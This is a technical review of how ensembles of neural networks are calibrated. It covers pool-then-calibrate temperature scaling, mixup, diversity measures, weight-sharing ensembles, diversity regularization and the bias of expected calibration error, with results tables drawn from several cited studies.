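Temperature scaling can recalibrate an ensemble's predictions at several stages. Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021), list four options: do nothing, calibrate each member and then average, combine and calibrate in a single step, or average first and then calibrate the result. They recommend the last option, which they call pool-then-calibrate.

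Averaged probabilities have no logits of their own, so pool-then-calibrate uses their logarithms instead. With $\bar{p}$ for the averaged probabilities and $T$ for the temperature, the final probability of class $y$ is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\bar{p}(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_k \bar{p}(k \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

One fits the temperature $T$ as for a single model. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. For example, $T = 0.5$ turns an average probability of 0.77 in a two-class task into 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92.

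Calibrating the members before averaging does not replace calibrating the average, because an ensemble of calibrated members that gains accuracy is underconfident. In the earlier example, two models always forecast 0.25 or 0.75. Both are already calibrated, so scaling them separately changes nothing, and their average keeps its ECE of 0.125. Applying a low temperature to the average pushes 0.75 towards 1 and 0.25 towards 0 but leaves 0.50 unchanged. The true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.50, so the ECE falls almost to zero. Real ensembles are harder to correct, but the correction also makes their forecasts more confident.

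Fredsgaard and Schmidt use another approach, joint temperature scaling. It divides every member's logits by one shared temperature and averages the probabilities, but it chooses the temperature that minimizes the *ensemble's* NLL. The members can therefore stay overconfident by about the amount that averaging removes. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that this worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate.

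Pool-then-calibrate never changes the predicted class, but scaling before averaging can. If three members give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.35, their average is 0.55 and the ensemble predicts A over B. Dividing all their logits by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.997, 0.22 and 0.22, which lowers the average to 0.48 and changes the prediction to B.

Instead of averaging the members' outputs, one can train a small model that combines and calibrates them in one step. Schulze, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on ensembles whose five members shared one network and had separate final layers, so they differed very little. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the members had ECEs between 8.0% and 8.4%, and averaging them gave 7.75%. A single layer trained on all five outputs reduced the ECE to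 3.64% and left accuracy almost unchanged (77.2% against 77.3%).

### Small training sets and mixup

Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles of networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images. Much of their work concerns mixup, a common form of data augmentation that blends pairs of training images and their labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Networks trained on such labels learn to give less extreme probabilities, and Rahaman and Thiery found that these networks are typically underconfident.

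The results compare a single network, the plain average of the networks' probabilities, and pool-then-calibrate. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina.

| Dataset | Training images | Single network, ECE (%) | Plain average, ECE (%) | Pool-then-calibrate, ECE (%) |
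|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Imagenette | 1,000 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| MNIST | 500 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |

Plain averaging raised accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points on all five datasets, but it also worsened the ECE on each, and the averaged predictions were more underconfident than the single networks'. Rescaling the averaged predictions with a single temperature brought the ECE below that of a single network on four of the datasets and matched it on the fifth, the retina photographs, where the recalibrated ensemble still had a slightly better NLL and Brier score.

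The temperature is uncertain when data are this scarce. On CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery fitted it on only 50 held-out images, and the ECE was 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points depending on which images they held out.

Adding members made plain averaging less well calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. The Brier score still improved at each step, from 0.464 to 0.432. With pool-then-calibrate, the ECE was about 3% at every size from four to fifteen.

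These ensembles were underconfident before recalibration because mixup had already removed the overconfidence that averaging would otherwise have helped to correct. A single CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 20.7% without mixup and 7.0% with it. Rahaman and Thiery also found that the amount of mixup made almost no difference to the ensemble's calibration once they had given each network its own temperature.

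The problem also occurs on larger datasets and when the predictions don't come from independently trained networks. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets and averaged twenty predictions from each of two methods that take less compute than training separate networks. SWAG draws several sets of weights from a single training run, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% with SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% with Monte Carlo dropout.

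Wen and colleagues (2020) also studied how data augmentation affects ensemble calibration. Wu and Gales cite their work and Rahaman and Thiery's as reporting seemingly contradictory findings on how the members' calibration relates to the ensemble's. Differences in the members' starting confidence can explain such contradictions. A later method, CAMixup, modifies mixup for use with ensembles, and Rahaman and Thiery describe it as promising.

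Mixup can therefore distort a comparison between diverse and deep ensembles. If only the diverse ensemble includes some members trained with mixup, its members have lower average confidence even before their predictions are combined.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (November 2025) give practical guidance on when to tune members separately and when to tune the ensemble as a whole. They tested ensembles of four or eight networks with the same architecture on four tasks: classifying images, graphs, tables and text.

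They found joint temperature scaling better than giving each member its own temperature, but the improvement was often modest. In the image ensemble, separate temperatures improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened the ensemble's. Joint scaling improved the ensemble's ECE on the image, table and text tasks but could worsen it for the graph networks, which had by far the smallest training set.

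Joint scaling needs held-out images that no member has trained on, which leaves fewer for training. A shared held-out set of 1–5% of the data usually worked best. Larger sets reduced accuracy, and smaller ones gave unstable temperatures. When data are scarce, Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest an overlapping scheme in which each member shares half of its held-out data with one neighbour and the other half with another. Pairs of members can then be tested together, and every example is still used to train some members.

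Joint early stopping gave the most consistent benefit. It ends training when the ensemble's loss on held-out data stops improving, whereas ordinary early stopping is based on each member's own loss. This let the members train for longer, which generally worsened their own NLL and calibration but lowered the ensemble's error rate and NLL. The ensemble's ECE improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit, probably because the extra training made the members overconfident by roughly the amount that averaging removes.

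The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was less consistent. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose its strength for the ensemble instead of for a single network, the chosen penalty was weaker on three of the four tasks. The image ensemble's ECE fell from 0.009 to 0.006, but the tabular ensemble's rose from 0.001 to 0.004. NLL, which they used to choose the penalty, improved slightly in both cases.

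This advice is based on deep ensembles, so it applies to diverse ones only by analogy. Using a shared temperature assumes that the members' logits are on similar scales, which is reasonable for copies of one architecture but not for a mixture in which some members are much more confident than others.

### Mixed architectures after recalibration

Wu and Gales compared recalibrated same-architecture and mixed-architecture ensembles on CIFAR-100. They trained ten networks of each of four architectures: LeNet (a small 1998 design) and the much stronger DenseNet-100, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-28. Each architecture's ten networks form a deep ensemble, and the mixed ensembles are averages of these deep ensembles. They held out 5,000 images for fitting temperatures and tested on 10,000 others.

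They recalibrated the averaged predictions in two ways. The first uses a single temperature. The second divides the predictions into six confidence ranges and gives each its own temperature.

| Ensemble | Networks | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no recalibration (%) | ECE, one temperature (%) | ECE, six temperatures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 10 | 49.2 | 11.55 | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| DenseNet-100 | 10 | 81.3 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.31 |
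| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 82.7 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 10 | 83.5 | 3.22 | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| Three stronger architectures, equal weights | 30 | 83.5 | 3.34 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| All four, equal weights | 40 | 83.3 | 15.51 | 1.96 | 1.22 |
| All four, fitted weights | 40 | 83.7 | 3.74 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

Averaging can improve or worsen a deep ensemble's calibration, depending on how overconfident its members are. A single DenseNet-100 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 11.7%, and averaging ten of them reduced the ECE to 2.5% without any recalibration. A single LeNet was not badly overconfident, with an ECE of only 2.9%, and averaging ten of them raised the ECE to 11.6%.

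Without recalibration, the mixtures had no advantage. Combining the three stronger architectures gave an ECE of 3.34%, higher than that of any of the three alone. Giving LeNet a quarter of the weight raised the ECE to 15.5% but hardly affected accuracy. The LeNet ensemble spreads its probability widely, so it lowered the mixture's confidence on images that the other networks classified correctly. Fitted weights avoided most of this by giving LeNet only 1% of the weight.

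Recalibrating with one temperature reversed the order. The deep ensembles of stronger networks then had ECEs of 1.56–1.83%, while the mixtures that gave LeNet little or no weight had ECEs of 1.14–1.38%. Wu and Gales also recalibrated each architecture's ensemble before mixing all four. The mixture had an ECE of 2.24%, which a final temperature reduced to 1.20%. Recalibrating the ensembles first added little, since the final temperature alone gave about the same ECE, 1.14%.

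After recalibration, the mixtures' ECE was about 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than the deep ensembles'. It is doubtful that diversity was responsible. The mixtures contain 30 or 40 networks and the deep ensembles contain 10, and Wu and Gales did not test a deep ensemble of 30 or 40. The advantage also depends on the method of recalibration. With six temperatures, the Wide ResNet ensemble alone reached 1.20%, the same as the mixture of all four architectures with one temperature. The mixtures' ECEs with six temperatures were 0.85–1.67%, which overlaps heavily with the 1.20–1.71% of the three stronger deep ensembles. The deep ensembles' results varied by about 0.2 to 0.5 points in either direction between repeated runs, which is as large as most of the differences.

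The mixtures' advantage in NLL is clearer. After recalibration, the best deep ensemble had an NLL of 0.61 and the mixture with fitted weights had 0.57, a difference many times larger than the variation between runs. The mixture's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, so most of the gain came from better probabilities rather than more correct predictions. The mixture's larger number of networks may also explain part of this gain.

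Recalibration removes most of the difference in ECE, which makes sense because disagreement affects calibration mainly by lowering the ensemble's overall confidence relative to its accuracy. Temperature scaling can make the same adjustment to any ensemble, so it brings both a slightly overconfident deep ensemble and a slightly underconfident diverse ensemble close to calibration. But it can't add information about which predictions are right, so an advantage in NLL or accuracy can remain.

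This equalising effect depends on held-out data that resemble the data the ensemble will be used on. Rahaman and Thiery found that their CIFAR-10 networks became more overconfident on test images less similar to the training images, with or without mixup. A single temperature applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar images, so it can't remove an error that grows with distance from the training set. If a diverse ensemble's members disagree more on unfamiliar images, its confidence falls on those images, where a fixed temperature would leave it too high. Wu and Gales tested only on images from the same source as the held-out ones, so their results don't show whether this happens.

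## Where disagreement comes from and what it costs

Recalibration can correct an ensemble's overall confidence, but new information about which predictions are right can come only from members that make different mistakes. Of the usual ways to make separately trained networks differ, changing the random initialization has the least effect and changing the training data has the most. Forcing members to disagree usually makes each one weaker, and in large networks this loss tends to outweigh the gain.

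### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the disagreement between two members. Weak models disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, also divide disagreement by the error rate of the model they are comparing with a reference network.

Other measures count mistakes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) uses error inconsistency, the share of inputs that exactly one of two models gets right. *DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021) uses the ratio error, the number of inputs that exactly one model gets wrong divided by the number that both get wrong.

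Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 images correctly:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only the first right | 10 |
| Only the second right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same class | 4 |
| Both wrong, different classes | 6 |

Their disagreement is (10 + 10 + 6) / 100 = 0.26, or 1.3 after dividing by the error rate of 0.20. The error inconsistency is 0.20 and the ratio error is 20 / 10 = 2.

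Unlike these measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes account of confidence. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, and some papers call it mutual information. In a two-class task, two members that give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a divergence of 0.37. Two members that both give 0.5 have a divergence of zero, although each is very unsure. The divergence is large only when members are confident and contradict each other.

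### Random starts

Fort and colleagues tested how much a network's predictions change when it is trained from a new random start. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run made largely the same predictions. Copies trained from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their predictions differed much more, by about the same amount for every pair.

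They also made variants of a single trained network by switching off random units, adding noise modelled on the last steps of training, or moving the weights in random directions. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's, even when the weights had moved far. At the same accuracy, networks trained from new random starts disagreed more than variants made by any of these methods, and the difference was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

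The usual explanation is that networks with different initializations reach different local optima of the training loss. These optima are separate valleys in a landscape whose height is the loss. Each valley holds a different function that fits the training data about equally well, while variants of one network all lie in the same valley. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes high-loss barriers between the valleys. These barriers lie along straight lines between valleys, but Fort and colleagues point out that curved paths of low loss connect the pairs researchers have examined.

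Additional random starts soon add little variety. According to the survey, five members is the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that, while compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of members. In Rame and Cord's example with a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, one network classified 71.3% of images correctly, three reached 76.5%, five 77.8% and ten 78.6%.

### Different training settings

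The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same kinds of image. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray instead gave each of four members a different strength of augmentation. To save compute, they used BatchEnsemble, in which the members share one set of weights and each rescales it with a few numbers of its own.

They tried three changes to training. AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image. Adversarial perturbation shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss. Stochastic depth leaves the images alone and randomly skips parts of the network. In the control ensembles, all members trained with the same strength or, for adversarial perturbation, with strengths that changed places at random. The table gives the ECE in percent on held-out images and on corrupted versions of the test images:

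| Change to training | Strength across members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.57 | 5.04 | 13.2 | 19.9 |
| AugMix | Different | 1.41 | 4.69 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| AugMix | Same | 1.48 | 4.76 | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial | Different | 1.29 | 4.75 | 13.2 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial | Same | 1.34 | 4.49 | 14.3 | 19.9 |
| Stochastic depth | Different | 1.45 | 8.50 | 14.2 | 24.7 |
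| Stochastic depth | Same | 1.70 | 9.91 | 15.6 | 28.7 |

Different strengths gave the lower ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this result, but the tables and the conclusion support it. The error rates showed no clear trend, so the improvement probably came from lower confidence on wrong predictions rather than from more correct ones.

Most of the differences are small compared with the effect of the augmentation itself. AugMix halved the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100, and varying its strength between members lowered it by another half a point. Part of that half point may come from a difference in average strength, since the varied members used levels 1 to 4, an average of 2.5, while the control members all used level 3.

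Members can also differ in their hyperparameters, as in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020). Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that varied members make the best ensembles, but note that its members still learned by similar methods. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) places it among many proposals for more diverse ensembles, few of which have beaten an ordinary deep ensemble by more than a modest margin.

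### Different architectures, objectives and training data

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the main sources of variety on one scale. They paired an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, with other models from a collection of 82. Some partners differed from it only in their random initialization. Others differed in hyperparameters such as the learning rate (51 models), architecture (17), training objective (2) or training data (12). The last group includes CLIP and ALIGN, which learn from large collections of images paired with text. Most comparisons used only models with accuracies of 74–78%, so that the ensemble members had similar accuracy.

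Error inconsistency was lowest between models that differed only in their random starts and highest between models trained on different data. The accuracy gained by averaging rose with error inconsistency. The largest gain came from pairing a ResNet-50 with a version of ALIGN that had no training on ImageNet labels. Their accuracies were 76.5% and 75.5% separately, and 83.4% together.

The gain depends on two quantities. One is the error inconsistency. The other is the conversion rate, the share of those inputs on which the ensemble sides with the model that is right. If both models are right, so is their average, and if both are wrong, the average nearly always is too. This gives

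**accuracy gained ≈ (conversion rate − ½) × error inconsistency**

In the example with 100 images, an ensemble that gets 14 of the 20 contested images right has an accuracy of 84%, which is (0.7 − 0.5) × 20 = 4 points above the models' average. The ensemble of the ResNet and ALIGN gained 7.4 points over their average accuracy, so at least about 15% of the images must have been contested, even if the ensemble got all of them right.

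The conversion rate also rose as training methods became more different. Two networks that differed only in their random initialization were about equally confident on the images they disagreed about, so confidence was a poor guide to which one was right. Models trained on different data tended to be more confident on the images that only they classified correctly. CLIP did better on classes of human-made objects, while the ResNet did better on natural classes.

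A gain this large affects calibration. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model before combining them, because this gave the best ensembles. If the scaling made each model's average confidence equal to its accuracy, averaging the two models' probabilities would give an average confidence of at most 76%. The ensemble is right 83.4% of the time, so its ECE would be at least 7.4%. The strongest source of useful disagreement is therefore also the most likely to leave an ensemble underconfident until someone recalibrates the averaged probabilities.

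### Members that share weights

Training several large networks is expensive, and methods such as BatchEnsemble avoid most of the cost. The danger is that the members end up nearly identical. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with a single ResNet-18, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Divergence between members | ECE, corrupted images (%) | Divergence, corrupted images |
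|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 3.4 | – | 32.3 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 30.8 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 25.1 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 20.6 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was barely better calibrated than the single network. Across the three ensemble methods, those whose members diverged more had lower ECE. Monte Carlo dropout lowered ECE without raising accuracy on the clean images, which is consistent with the idea that disagreement corrects overconfidence.

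The shared weights explain the lack of variety. A layer that maps 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which all BatchEnsemble members share, and each member has only 2,000 numbers of its own to rescale them. In a second test, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits. The four BatchEnsemble members had nearly the same weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, while the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

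The researchers attribute much of the difference from earlier, better results for BatchEnsemble to scale. The earlier experiments used wider and deeper networks and made 250 to 375 passes through the training data, against 75 in the new test. The ensemble members in Stickland and Murray's augmentation experiments shared weights in the same way, so varying the augmentation may have helped because the members would otherwise have been nearly identical. Separately trained networks might gain less from it.

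Sharing weights does not always hurt calibration. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) started from models already trained extensively on general data. They split each weight matrix into directions and strengths (the singular values). The members share the directions and each learns its own strengths, which adds about 1% more parameters.

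The table compares the ECE (in percent) of this method, a deep ensemble, and a single model that learned only one set of strengths. The first four tasks use images, and the last two use text.

| Task | Deep ensemble | Singular value ensemble | Single model, strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Textures | 7.6 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Pets | 13.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
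| Film reviews | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Science questions | 9.9 | 3.8 | 12.1 |

The singular value ensemble had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble on five of the six tasks, although on CIFAR-100 the mutual information between its members was much lower. This may be because the way the pretrained model was adapted improved calibration more than disagreement did. The last column shows that the single model already had a lower ECE than either ensemble on CIFAR-100 and the pet photographs. The comparison on science questions is also uneven because one ensemble had 16 members and the other had three.

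Overshoot also occurred on the pet photographs, where training lasted only about 200 steps. A single model fine-tuned in the standard way had an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 8.6%, while the deep ensemble had an accuracy of 89.2% and an ECE of 13.3%. Overconfident predictions can add at most 10.8 points to the ECE of a model that is 89.2% accurate, so some of the ensemble's calibration error must be underconfidence. BatchEnsemble did far worse, with an accuracy of 70.5% and an ECE of 48.7%, and by the same reasoning at least 19 points of that are underconfidence.

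### Forcing members to disagree

Instead of hoping that members will differ, researchers can add a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement. Abe and colleagues tested this on 574 ensembles, most of them with four members of the same architecture. They used four versions of the term. One of them is the Jensen gap for NLL, which is the second bracket in this loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ensemble NLL} + (1 + \gamma)\,\bigl(\text{average member NLL} - \text{ensemble NLL}\bigr)$$

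At $\gamma = 0$, the loss reduces to the average member NLL, which is ordinary separate training. A negative $\gamma$ encourages disagreement, and a positive $\gamma$ discourages it. As $\gamma$ approaches −1, only the ensemble's own loss counts, so training no longer rewards members for performing well individually.

The effect depended on network size. The small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet, and the large ones included an 18-layer ResNet and a DenseNet. The table counts an ensemble as more or less accurate than ordinary training only if the difference was more than two standard errors.

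| Training | Networks | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement encouraged | Small | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Disagreement encouraged | Large | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Disagreement discouraged | Small | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Disagreement discouraged | Large | 40 | 78 | 37 |

Encouraging disagreement therefore made 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles worse and improved 10%. For small networks, the main text of the paper gives a slightly different count, with 73% of 86 ensembles improving. Even for small networks, one of the four terms was unreliable, making 11 of 23 ensembles worse and 10 better. Abe and colleagues found similar trends for NLL, the Brier score and ECE. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three 18-layer ResNets reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement and 70.2% with strong encouragement.

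Their explanation is that most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each give an image's true class a probability of 0.98. They can disagree more on this image only if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 0.58, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.88 and its NLL rises from 0.02 to 0.13. Disagreement helps on images where the members would otherwise share a mistake, but the loss term can't target only those images, because nobody knows in advance which test predictions will be wrong.

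The same reasoning applies to calibration. Abe and colleagues found that about 55% of ResNet-50 predictions on ImageNet had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right. Lowering the confidence of all these predictions by 0.1 without changing any answers would lower the ensemble's average confidence by 0.055 and leave its accuracy unchanged. This would improve calibration only if the ensemble was overconfident by at least about 0.03.

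Several further tests support the explanation. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly most of the images on which encouraging disagreement had raised it most. Networks trained with a squared-error loss have outputs with no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Encouraging disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles of large networks trained this way. Label smoothing, which trains networks to be less confident, reduced the damage from encouraging disagreement but did not remove it.

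### Diversity training and calibration error

Two other studies report ECE for training methods of this kind, and their results seem to conflict. The first presents Rame and Cord's method, DICE, which encourages variety in the members' internal features rather than in their predictions. A small separate network learns to tell whether two members' features come from the same image or from two images of the same class. The members train to make these two cases indistinguishable, so that they share information about the class but not about incidental details such as the background.

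The experiments used ensembles of four ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-100. The networks shared their early layers, and the ensembles averaged their members' logits. ADP is an older method that pushes apart the probabilities members give to the wrong classes.

| Training | ECE before scaling (%) | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling (%) | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.47 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 1.038 |
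| Independent members | 7.45 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.810 |
| DICE | 4.05 | 1.11 | 2.59 | 0.798 |
| ADP | 21.14 | 0.64 | 2.99 | 0.851 |

Before temperature scaling, the ensemble of independent members was overconfident, so its temperature is above 1. DICE removed most of the excess confidence, but ADP removed so much that its ensemble was badly underconfident.

After temperature scaling, independent training had a lower ECE than DICE (1.60% against 2.59%). DICE kept a small advantage in NLL and accuracy (77.5% against 76.7%). It also did slightly better on a variant of ECE that chooses its bins differently, so the ranking depends on the measure. A single temperature could also provide the ECE improvement that DICE gave before scaling.

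The second study is by Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*. They compared three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, each with five ResNet-20 members. A TreeNet shares the early layers and BatchEnsemble shares nearly everything. Besides ADP, they tested their own method, Sample Diversity, which rewards disagreement only on images of random noise and so leaves predictions on real images alone. The figures are ECEs in percent, all after temperature scaling:

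| Ensemble | Images | Ordinary training | ADP | Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Clean | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| TreeNet | Clean | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | Clean | 9.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Deep ensemble | Corrupted | 17.0 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| TreeNet | Corrupted | 23.4 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | Corrupted | 28.5 | 17.1 | 17.5 |

On clean images, diversity training helped more when the members shared more weights. It cut BatchEnsemble's ECE by about two thirds, while ADP made the deep ensemble worse. Diversity training mostly recovered the calibration lost to weight sharing, since the best BatchEnsemble still had a higher ECE on clean images than the deep ensemble with ordinary training, and only matched it on corrupted images.

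Weight sharing does not fully explain why the two studies disagree. After scaling, ADP lowered the ECE of a TreeNet in Mehrtens and colleagues' study but raised the ECE of a very similar ensemble in Rame and Cord's. The datasets differ, and Mehrtens and colleagues used ADP at a quarter of its original strength, which may have prevented the overshoot.

The improvements on corrupted images are probably larger than they would be in practice. Mehrtens and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each level of corruption, using labelled images from the test set itself. A hospital with a new scanner would have no such labels at first. The comparison is still informative because the ensembles with diversity training had lower ECEs even with an ideal temperature at each level.

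### Varied members or stronger members

Members with different architectures can disagree without any loss of individual performance. To test whether this helps, Abe and colleagues built mixed ensembles of four members with similar strength. They made 1,050 for CIFAR-10, from 31 architectures, and 427 for ImageNet, from 92. They then compared the NLL of these ensembles with that of 22 deep ensembles for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

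When the members' average NLL was the same, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than deep ensembles, though the ImageNet result is based on only three deep ensembles. The strength of the members made a much larger difference. The best ensembles had the strongest members, even though strong architectures tend to make nearly the same predictions, while the predictions of weak ones such as AlexNet vary a great deal. The pattern was the same on shifted versions of both datasets.

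Choosing ensemble members for their diversity does no harm in itself, but it may mean passing over better models, which Abe and colleagues call an opportunity cost. Ensembles of decision trees behave differently, since the best random forests were the most diverse. Widening small ResNets also made their ensembles both better and more diverse, but beyond a certain size the ensembles kept improving while their diversity shrank.

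The ImageNet results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues look more favourable to variety, since adding one well-chosen model raised accuracy by seven points. That model had different training data, and Abe and colleagues accept that additional data is one of the few reliable sources of useful variety. However, a larger single model can do better than such a pair. The pair reached 83.4%, while a larger version of CLIP reached 85.1% alone. Adding a much weaker ImageNet model to that version of CLIP raised its accuracy to 85.7%.

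Choosing strong members does not guarantee a low ECE, because some strong networks, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested, are underconfident even before averaging.

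## How far a difference in ECE can be trusted

Many reported differences in ECE between diverse and deep ensembles are smaller than one percentage point. On a typical test set of 10,000 examples, chance and the choice of bins can produce differences of several tenths of a point, and much larger ones on smaller test sets. A large difference is more trustworthy, especially if it holds when the number of bins changes.

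### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, and each really has an 80% chance of being right. The bin's accuracy still varies between test sets, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. ECE counts the gap between accuracy and confidence as positive whether accuracy is too high or too low, so the gaps don't cancel when averaged over many test sets. Their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.032. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap is 0.010.

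A perfectly calibrated model therefore has a positive measured ECE. The difference between the average measured value and the true one is called bias. For a calibrated model with $n$ predictions split equally among $M$ bins, all with confidence near $p$, the average measured ECE is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \sqrt{p(1-p)} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}$$

At a confidence of 0.8, this gives the following values for a true ECE of zero:

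| Test examples | 15 bins | 50 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Quadrupling the test set halves the bias, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it. Accurate classifiers usually have less bias than the table suggests, because most of their predictions have confidence near 1. At a confidence of 0.98, the chance variation in accuracy is about a third of what it is at 0.8.

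Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias for realistic models. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, describing how often each confidence occurs and how accuracy depends on it. They then simulated predictions from these curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also estimated how much data it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. Detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% are reliably detectable. (They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps and takes the square root of their average.)

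Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, ran a similar test on 176 two-class models trained on tabular data. For each model, they estimated how often the event happened at each predicted probability, treated that estimate as the truth and drew new outcomes from it. The median true calibration error was about 0.012. The usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high nearly nine times out of ten, typically by about a third.

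### The number and kind of bins

Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance but can hide real miscalibration, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.86, and the other half have a confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.81. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.835, so its gap is zero, although every prediction is off by five points. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *h-calibration* that zero error with one set of bins does not guarantee a small error with another.

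Binning can therefore make ECE too low, while a limited test set tends to make it too high. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates the same two sources of error and proves an upper limit on the average error from limited data. Like the formula above, this limit grows with the square root of the ratio of bins to test examples. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the size of the test set, so 15 bins can't be the best choice for every study.

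ECE also depends on where the bins are placed. Equal-width bins put most of an accurate classifier's predictions into the top bin and leave too few in the others to measure their accuracy reliably. Equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, each hold the same number of predictions. They gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned measures that Roelofs and colleagues tested.

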